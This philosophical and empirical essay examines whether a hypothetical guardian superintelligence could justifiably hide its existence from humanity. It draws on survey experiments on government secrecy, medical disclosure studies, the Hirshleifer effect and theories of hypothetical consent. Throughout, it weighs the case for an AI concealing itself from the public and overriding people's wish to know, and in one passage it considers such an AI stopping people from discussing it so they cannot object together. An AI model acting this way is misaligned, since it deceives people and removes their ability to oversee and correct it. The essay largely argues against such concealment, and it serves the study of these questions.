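### Forgiving secrecy that succeeds

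Governments also ask the public to accept secrecy for its own good, usually in foreign policy. *Why So Secretive?* (Myrick 2020) used three survey experiments, with about 1,000 people each, to study how Americans judge covert operations. Respondents read about a crisis abroad, such as a dictator torturing his people while rebels tried to overthrow him. In that scenario, the US government helped the rebels, either openly or in complete secrecy from the American public. Respondents rated the government's actions on a seven-point scale before and after learning whether the operation had succeeded.

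| Experiment | Effect of secrecy before people knew the outcome | Effect of secrecy afterwards | Effect of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| money and weapons, or troops | −0.60 | −0.16 | +1.20 |
| troops, with or without strong public opposition | −0.57 | −0.29 | +1.21 |
| secrecy gave no military advantage | −0.89 | −0.55 | +1.19 |

People disliked secrecy, but they cared much more about whether the operation worked. In the second experiment, some respondents read that more than 80% of the public opposed intervention, which lowered their approval but did not make them significantly more hostile to secrecy. When Myrick repeated the first experiment with another 1,000 people who learned the outcome before giving any rating, the effect of secrecy was even smaller.

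These are probably the best results for a defender who relies on approval in hindsight. Myrick's respondents learned that their government had hidden something from them and mostly forgave it if things turned out well. People who discovered that a guardian had prevented a nuclear war might be similarly forgiving.

But people can forgive secrecy and still prefer openness. In all three experiments, respondents on average rated open operations higher than secret ones, even after they knew the outcome. If a guardian could achieve the same results in the open, they would presumably prefer that. The defender of concealment has to reply that it couldn't, because disclosure would take away people's sense of purpose. Myrick's experiments can't test that reply, since a secret operation against a foreign dictator doesn't affect whether voters at home find their lives meaningful.

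People's tolerance of secrecy also depends on the reason for it. In *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, Myrick (2023) found that people generally disliked secret talks between governments. They were more tolerant when the talks involved sensitive information or when secrecy made an agreement more likely, and less tolerant when a government was trying to avoid criticism at home. In Asimov's story, Susan Calvin's second explanation for the Machines' silence is that people would fight the changes if they knew about them, which looks uncomfortably like the justification respondents liked least.

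Secrecy sometimes impresses people. Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014), in *The Secrecy Heuristic*, found that Americans gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) reports that statements from unnamed officials can increase support for military action, because people infer that the action will succeed. Both effects depend on people knowing that someone has a secret. They might help a guardian that announced itself and kept its methods secret, but they can't create support for one that nobody knows about.

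All of Myrick's respondents also knew that the United States had a government that sometimes acted in secret. They could vote it out, and Congress could investigate it. Their tolerance therefore covers secrecy about what a known authority does. It's hard to infer that they would accept an authority whose existence was secret.

### What people want from a superintelligence

Tegmark (2017), in *Superintelligence survey*, reports on an online survey that accompanied his book *Life 3.0* and had 14,866 responses at the published count. Respondents said whether they wanted superintelligence to exist, who should control it if it arrived, and which of the book's 12 scenarios they preferred. One of the 12 was the protector god, so anyone who chose it in effect endorsed a hidden guardian.

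The survey can't establish what an informed public would want. Respondents chose to take part, and people who answer a survey about a book on superintelligence are likely to be unusually interested in the subject. The large number of responses does not correct for that. Someone who prefers the protector god may like its benevolence or light touch and only tolerate its hiding. A person who ranks another scenario first may still find a hidden guardian acceptable.

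Opinion about real AI development, by contrast, weakly suggests that people would want to know about a guardian. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce the risks of AI, reported in October 2025 that three-quarters of American adults wanted strong regulation of AI development, like that for medicines, rather than self-regulation by the industry. The public can't oversee a guardian it doesn't know about. But people who distrust AI companies might feel differently about an AI that had somehow proved its benevolence.

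### An experiment that would ask directly

None of the studies described here separates the wish not to know about a guardian from approval of its hiding. A survey experiment could do this by adapting Myrick's method. Researchers would recruit a nationally representative sample and describe a superintelligence that prevents wars and epidemics. Each person would read one of four versions, chosen at random:

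- Everyone knows that the guardian exists and can look up what it has done.
- Everyone knows that it exists, but it keeps its interventions secret.
- Nobody knows that it exists.
- Nobody knows that it exists, and it lets some people die whom it could save, because saving them would reveal it.

The guardian would save the same number of lives in the first three versions, so that people would not favour one just because it worked better. Comparing the first two would measure attitudes to secrecy about details, as in Myrick's experiments. Comparing the second and third would measure attitudes to secrecy about the guardian's existence alone. The fourth would add the drawback that Tegmark describes.

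Respondents would then say how much they approved of the arrangement, whether they would want to know about such a guardian, and whether it should be allowed to hide from people who do want to know. They could also answer "not sure." If the endorsement claim is right, most people should approve of the third version and accept the guardian hiding even from those who want to know. The own-information reading gives no reason to expect this, and many people might decline the knowledge for themselves but object to the guardian withholding it from others.

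The sample would need to be fairly large. Suppose 50% of people approve of one version and 45% of another. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed for each version is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,560

The four versions together would therefore require about 6,200 people.

Researchers could also use the experiment to test step 3. Half of the respondents would imagine that a guardian might exist and say whether they would want to know. The other half would imagine learning that one had been hiding for 50 years and say whether they wished they had never found out. Some in each half could read the best arguments on both sides and answer again a few weeks later. If approval of hiding fell as people learned more, the endorsement claim would be doubtful even if a majority had approved at first.

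The main weakness of this design is that the researchers would assert that the guardian was benevolent. In reality people would have to judge that for themselves, so a further version should leave it uncertain. The answers would also be hypothetical, and the research on Huntington's disease shows that such answers can differ greatly from what people do.

A laboratory game could test the sense of agency with real choices. Small teams would work on a difficult task while a computer program quietly corrected some of their mistakes. Afterwards, the researchers would tell half the teams about the program and ask everyone how proud they were of the result. They would then explain the program to the remaining teams and have everyone play another game in which it might or might not be helping, letting each player choose at the end whether to find out. If many players declined, that would be the first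 direct evidence in this research that people give up information to protect the feeling that they succeeded by their own efforts. However, these players would already know that such a program existed when they made their choice.

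## From separate wishes to a secret kept from everyone

Suppose a survey found that most people would rather not know about a guardian superintelligence. By step 4 of the argument, the guardian could then keep everyone unaware. But a person's wish not to know concerns only their own knowledge. If one sister wants her test result and the other doesn't want hers, a clinic can respect both wishes. Concealing the guardian from the public would give everyone the same outcome, including the people who want to know.

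Kornhauser's *Reflections on Deliberate Ignorance* distinguishes the person who decides that someone will be ignorant from the person who is ignorant. A woman who declines a Huntington's test is both. In a double-blind drug trial, the experimenter decides that the doctors, patients and data analysts won't know who got the drug. Kornhauser finds government censorship harder to classify. If the government counts as part of society, society is choosing its own ignorance, but if it is a separate body, it is keeping other people ignorant. The guardian is a separate body, since the public didn't create its policy of hiding or appoint it to choose one.

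### Counting the frustrated wishes

Suppose that, of 100 people, 57 would rather not know whether a guardian exists and 43 want to know. Germans split roughly this way over whether they want to know if there is life after death. Assume for now that people care only about what they themselves learn.

| Policy | Frustrated among the 57 | Frustrated among the 43 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person chooses, and nobody else finds out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
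| Everyone is told | 57 | 0 | 57 |
| Nobody is told | 0 | 43 | 43 |
| The 43 are told, and they tell everyone else | 57 | 0 | 57 |

If people can choose separately whether to know, everyone gets what they want, and it doesn't matter which group is larger. The majority matters only if the news would spread. In that case, telling the 43 who want to know has the same result as telling everyone, and secrecy frustrates the fewest people.

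The news might also reach only some of the people who don't want it. If a fraction *r* of the 57 find out against their will, telling the 43 frustrates 57*r* people, while secrecy frustrates 43. By this count, the guardian should still answer the people who ask unless *r* is more than 43/57, or about 75%.

At least one of the 43 would probably reveal the secret. Even if each had an independent 95% chance of keeping it, the chance that all of them did would be only about 11%. Most people would dismiss a single neighbour who claimed to have heard from a superintelligence, but they could hardly dismiss 43% of the population. So the defender of concealment seems right that the guardian couldn't answer everyone who asked and stay hidden from the rest.

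The guardian could try to prevent this by stopping people from discussing what it had told them. Kornhauser points out that a group can't act together on a fact unless its members also know that the others know it. He suggests that some states control social media to stop opposition from forming in this way. A guardian that did the same would satisfy people's wish to know but leave them unable to object to it together.

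The count also gives every wish equal weight and leaves out what people want for others. Secrecy would lose its advantage if being denied the truth were more than about 1.3 times as bad as hearing it unwillingly. It would also lose if 15 of the 57 objected to keeping the truth from others, because secrecy would then go against the wishes of 58 people. This is a realistic possibility, since some women in the Icelandic cancer survey were not positive about being tested themselves but still wanted carriers to be informed.

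### When everyone is better off not hearing

In the count, every policy except separate choice frustrates someone. Step 4 would be much stronger if everyone had a reason to want the whole group to stay ignorant. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) describes such a case, now called the Hirshleifer effect. Public information can leave everyone worse off in expectation because it removes their chance to insure each other.

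Suppose a coin toss decides which of two people, Anna and Ben, will have an income of 100. The other will have 0. Each person's utility is the square root of their income, so an extra unit of income is worth less to them the more they already have. This makes them averse to risk. If they do nothing, each of them has an expected utility of

½ × √100 + ½ × √0 = 5

Before they know the result, they can agree that the winner will give half the money to the loser. Each then has 50 for certain, which gives a utility of

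√50 ≈ 7.07

Now suppose someone announces the result before they make this agreement. The winner no longer has a selfish reason to share. Before the announcement, Anna and Ben each have an even chance of being the winner, so the announcement, though free and accurate, lowers each one's expected utility by 2.07, back to 5.

They would even pay to prevent the announcement. If each paid *x* for silence and then shared the income, each would have 50 − *x* for certain. That is at least as good as hearing it if √(50 − *x*) is at least 5, so each would pay up to 25, which together is half of the total income.

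This is consistent with the standard result that free information can't hurt someone who is deciding alone. Anna could ignore the announcement, but she can't make Ben ignore it, and she needs his agreement to share the risk. Trimmer and colleagues give a similar example about banks, which may do better to agree in advance that none of them will learn which is the weakest, because the news could cause a wave of selling that a bank acting alone couldn't prevent.

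Hirshleifer also shows that private information can be valuable to one person even when it is useless to the group. In his example, people with identical holdings trade claims to corn whose value depends on an uncertain future. Someone who secretly learns what will happen can raise their expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21 by trading at the old prices, which leaves others worse off. If everyone learns it, prices adjust and expected utility stays at 9.54. This is another problem with telling only the people who ask about a guardian. Someone who knew that a guardian would prevent nuclear war might buy cheap land near a missile base from someone who had chosen not to know.

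The Hirshleifer effect needs several conditions, and knowledge of a guardian's existence meets few of them.

| Condition | Anna and Ben | A guardian's existence |
|---|---|---|
| The news is good for some people and bad for others | one gets 100 and the other 0 | partly, but protection from war or disease would benefit nearly everyone |
| People dislike risk | yes | probably |
| They would insure each other if they had not heard the news | yes, by agreeing to share | unlikely, because hardly anyone thinks of it as a risk to insure against |
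| The truth comes out later, so that the insurance can pay | yes, when the income arrives | no, if the guardian stays hidden permanently |
| Knowing earlier would not help people make better decisions | yes, because the total is always 100 | doubtful, because people might plan differently or ask the guardian for help |

Hirshleifer also finds that people have no overall reason to want or avoid news that arrives after they have made their trades and doesn't help them produce anything. He distinguishes foreknowledge of something everyone will eventually see, such as next year's weather, from the discovery of something that stays hidden until people uncover it. A guardian's existence is of the second kind. People could insure against someone discovering it, but they couldn't settle a contract about whether it exists while it stays hidden.

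The effect applies better to the guardian's plans than to its existence. If the guardian announced which people it would save from accidents next year, the others might be unable to buy life insurance. That is a good reason to keep some plans secret, but the guardian could do so and still let everyone know that it exists.

Even for ordinary economic news, the effect doesn't always make silence the best policy. *The Two Faces of Information* models an economy in which public information helps people prepare for shocks on their own but makes it harder for them to share risks with others. Accurate, free information is harmful when sharing risks protects people better than preparing alone. For most people, learning that a guardian existed would probably matter more for their own plans than for any insurance they hold.

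Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin published another well-known argument against public information in 2002. In their model, people want their actions to fit the facts, but also to match what everyone else does. They therefore rely too heavily on public announcements, which they know others have heard, and an error in an announcement misleads them all at once. If people already have good private information, a slightly more accurate announcement can make them worse off on average. However, a perfectly accurate one can't mislead them, so this is a better argument against spreading rumours about a guardian than against the guardian proving that it exists. *On the Importance of Information Quality and Returns* (2023) also finds that one effect of market information can raise welfare under some conditions, which might reverse the losses found by Hirshleifer and by Morris and Shin.

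### Choosing for other people

A person who doesn't want to know something may still think others should be told, or the other way round. Studies of serious illness show that this difference can be large. For *To Tell or Not to Tell*, Ghoshal, Salins and colleagues (2019) questioned 250 cancer patients and 250 family caregivers at a hospital in India, and tried to recruit them from different families. Patients said what they wanted to know, and caregivers said what they wanted their own relative to know. *Breaking Bad News in Ethnic Settings* reports a similar comparison in northern Sri Lanka. *Diagnostic disclosure in Alzheimer's Disease* describes a study of 156 people in an American retirement community, who said what they would want for themselves and for a spouse.

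| Information | Want to know it themselves | Want their relative to know |
|---|---|---|
| name of the illness (India) | 81.2% | 34.0% |
| expected length of survival (India) | 72.8% | 8.8% |
| cancer diagnosis (Sri Lanka) | 95% | 45% |
| cancer diagnosis (United States) | 91.7% | 80.2% |
| Alzheimer's diagnosis (United States) | 79.5% | 65.7% |

In India and Sri Lanka, the two columns come from different people, so some of the gap could reflect differences between patients and caregivers. For example, the Indian caregivers were about 12 years younger on average. The American figures don't have this problem, and they show a smaller gap in the same direction.

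The Indian study may also overstate how many patients want to know. Fewer than half of the patients approached took part, and some families stopped patients from participating. Ghoshal and colleagues assume that the patients whose families stopped them had not been told, so the study provides little evidence of what those patients wanted.

The relatives usually had kind motives. The Indian caregivers feared that the truth would cause stress, depression and loss of hope. In *Attitude toward dementia and preferences for diagnosis in Japanese health service consumers*, about a third of participants did not want a spouse to hear of a dementia diagnosis as soon as possible. Three-quarters of this group reasoned that the spouse could then live normally for as long as possible. This is close to Tegmark's explanation of why the protector god hides. But the Indian patients often wanted to know so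 that they could prepare and plan for their families. A protector's good intentions therefore don't guarantee that the person protected would agree to the concealment.

The caregivers' answers give a defender of concealment some support, because the caregivers approved of keeping someone else unaware. Step 4 needs that kind of approval, and the surveys about people's own knowledge can't provide it. But a public secret would also be kept from the people who approve of it. *Criteria for the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease* cites Brazilian research in which 58% of patients' relatives favoured telling the patient. Of the relatives who were against it, 90% would have wanted to know if they had been the patient themselves.

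The best evidence for the defender comes from Tokyo. *Disclosure of cancer diagnosis and prognosis* (Miyata, Tachimori and colleagues, 2004) surveyed registered voters, 246 of whom replied. Among those who wanted full and immediate disclosure of a cancer diagnosis, 69.6% would still go along with a doctor's discretion and 66.1% with a family member's decision. People can evidently want to know something and still let someone they trust decide whether to tell them. If the 43 people in the counting example felt the same way about a guardian, only 13 to 15 would object to its silence.

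This willingness may not be common elsewhere, or even in Tokyo today. In *What is a 'timely' diagnosis?*, 92% of Australian participants wanted to hear about dementia as soon as possible, and only 3% wanted to wait until their family thought it necessary. *Conspiracy of Silence in Head and Neck Cancer Diagnosis* notes that earlier studies of other cancers found a declining preference for concealment. The Tokyo voters were also giving discretion to a doctor or relative they could identify. They could tell that person their wishes in advance and ask questions later if they became suspicious.

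### Changing one's mind

A permanent secret would turn a refusal that may have been temporary into a lasting one. Walker (2020), in *Value of choice*, argues that accounts of patient choice focus too much on the act of choosing, and that having the opportunity to choose can itself be valuable. This may explain why someone could be content never to open a file and still object if the archive burned down. In the counting example, secrecy would give the 57 the ignorance they asked for but take away their opportunity to choose otherwise.

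The majority could also change. If 2% of the remaining refusers changed their minds each year and nobody moved the other way, the 57 would become a minority after seven years. The 2% is invented, and the German evidence on age suggests that some people might instead become less willing to know. But a guardian that justified its silence by the size of the majority would need to keep checking that most people still preferred not to know.

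The defender can reply that a guardian that stays silent can still reveal itself later, but people can't unlearn the news once they have it. Silence therefore has what economists call option value, the benefit of keeping a decision open. This is a good reason for the guardian not to rush, particularly if it is unsure how people would react.

However, the option belongs to the guardian, so the public would have to wait for it to change its policy, and many people would die before it did. The argument also weakens over time, because once the guardian has used the delay to learn how people would react, uncertainty is no longer a reason to wait.

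### Predicting approval and having it

A superintelligence might predict people's wishes better than their doctors, who sometimes predict them poorly. In *Truth Telling and Treatment Strategies in End-of-Life Care*, 98.1% of the patients surveyed wanted to be informed even if their condition was terminal, but 14.7% of physicians believed that their terminally ill patients would want only the family to know or would not want to know at all. Even if the guardian's predictions were perfect and it knew that every informed person would approve of its hiding, it still would not have their approval.

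John Rawls's theory of justice asks which principles people would agree to if they did not know their own talents, tastes or place in society. In *The Original Position*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objects that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". He imagines a poker game in which the players discover, in the middle of a hand, that a card is missing. One player suggests abandoning the hand, but another refuses because he is about to win. Before the game, he would probably have accepted a rule that a hand is abandoned if a card is missing, but he never did. Saying that he would have accepted the rule is only a way of saying that it is fair, and its fairness has to be defended on other grounds.

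In another of his examples, you would have accepted $100 for a painting on Monday because you did not know its value. On Tuesday you learn that it is worth much more. A court could not fairly make you sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because you would have agreed on Monday. Similarly, people who would have agreed to remain unaware of a guardian are not bound by that once they find out about it.

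Dworkin accepts that hypothetical consent sometimes matters. If a doctor finds an unconscious man who is bleeding, the fact that the man would have consented to a transfusion at the time helps to justify giving him one. Unlike the man, the public can answer questions, and it could vote on whether a guardian, if there is one, may hide. This difference counts against a defender of concealment who compares the public to the man because a hidden guardian can't consult it.

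Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, gives hypothetical consent a larger role by separating two reasons why actual consent matters. One is nonalienation, being able to live by commitments one regards as central to who one is. The other is sovereignty, having the final say over certain matters.

Enoch illustrates nonalienation with two unconscious patients who would both refuse a blood transfusion if awake. One is afraid of needles, and the other is a Christian Scientist whose religion forbids it. Enoch argues that treating the Christian Scientist is morally worse because her refusal comes from a commitment she identifies with, while the other patient may regard his fear as something to overcome. He also thinks hiding the transfusion afterwards from the patient who fears needles would be much less of a problem, even if both patients would be terribly upset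 to learn of it.

This somewhat helps the defender of concealment. If a person were only idly curious about a guardian, hiding it from them might do little damage to nonalienation. But the 43 would probably include scientists, religious believers and others whose lives center on the search for such truths. Hiding it from them would be more like giving the transfusion to the Christian Scientist.

Hypothetical consent can't satisfy sovereignty. Enoch imagines his daughter refusing to pass him the salt because she is worried about his health. He has no deep commitment to salt, but the decision is his, even though he would decide otherwise under better conditions. He thinks sovereignty is central to politics too. A dictatorship that governed in line with all its subjects' deepest commitments would still be a dictatorship if they had no say. He calls attempts to base political authority on hypothetical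 consent "hopeless".

How strongly this counts against a guardian depends on what the guardian does. One that only deflected asteroids would hardly be governing anyone. Tegmark's protector god nudges people throughout their lives and decides which disasters to allow, so it has a great deal of political power even if it never gives an order. For a guardian like that, accurately predicting that people would approve would not be enough to justify concealing it.

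A public vote in advance could provide some actual consent. People could vote to let any guardian stay hidden, and vote again every few years in case they changed their minds. Democracies already let majorities authorise some official secrets that minorities would like to see. A vote would answer part of the objection from sovereignty, provided the guardian revealed itself if it lost. But no such vote has taken place, so a guardian that hides today can't rely on one.

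### When some wishes have to lose

The defender's best reply is to accept most of these objections. If the guardian can't tell only the people who ask, and telling everyone would do great harm, then it has to stay secret even from those who want to know, without their consent. Governments keep the detailed designs of nuclear weapons secret for the same reason, even from citizens who would like to read them, and few people would call that wrong.

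This argument is sound if the harm is great enough, but it relies little on the evidence that people prefer ignorance. Suppose that *n* of the 100 people would rather not know, and that each frustrated wish, whether to know or not to know, counts as a loss of 1. Let *H* be any further net harm from disclosure, such as harm from panic or war. *H* is negative if these further effects do more good than harm, for example because disclosure lets the guardian save more lives. The total loss is then *n* + *H* from disclosure and 100 − *n* from secrecy.

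| People who would rather not know (*n*) | Further harm from disclosure (*H*) | Cost of disclosure | Cost of secrecy | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0 | 57 | 43 | secrecy |
| 43 | 0 | 43 | 57 | disclosure |
| 1 | 500 | 501 | 99 | secrecy |
| 99 | −500 | −401 | 1 | disclosure |

Secrecy is better if *H* is above 100, even if everyone wants to know, and disclosure is better if *H* is below −100, even if nobody does. The surveys can decide between secrecy and disclosure only when *H* is between these limits, where the further harm or benefit is fairly small. But a small harm makes it much harder to justify overriding the people who want to know.

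The defender might say that the surveys are evidence of harm, because people refuse information that they expect to upset them. This is partly right, but the calculation already counts their distress as part of the harm of frustrating their wish. The surveys also aren't evidence of panic or war. The studies of people who received bad genetic results found less lasting distress, on average, than many would expect.

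Enoch discusses a general form of this problem, which he calls the Transitivity Argument. If people would consent to something for certain reasons, and their hypothetical consent is supposed to justify it, then perhaps those reasons justify it directly and the consent adds nothing. He answers that hypothetical consent can still contribute to the justification when it doesn't matter why the person would agree. For example, a doctor may treat an unconscious patient whether she would have agreed out of love for her family or a wish to finish a philosophy paper. The defender can't use this answer, because the case for concealment depends on one particular reason, the harm that disclosure would do.

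For the reply to work, the defender would therefore have to show what would happen if people learned about the guardian. Tegmark answers that they would lose their sense of purpose, but nobody has measured how many people would feel this, how badly or for how long. The guardian might know, but the public would then have to trust its judgement about whether to reveal itself without being able to check it. If disclosure would be a catastrophe, the guardian would have a strong reason to hide even if everyone wanted to know.
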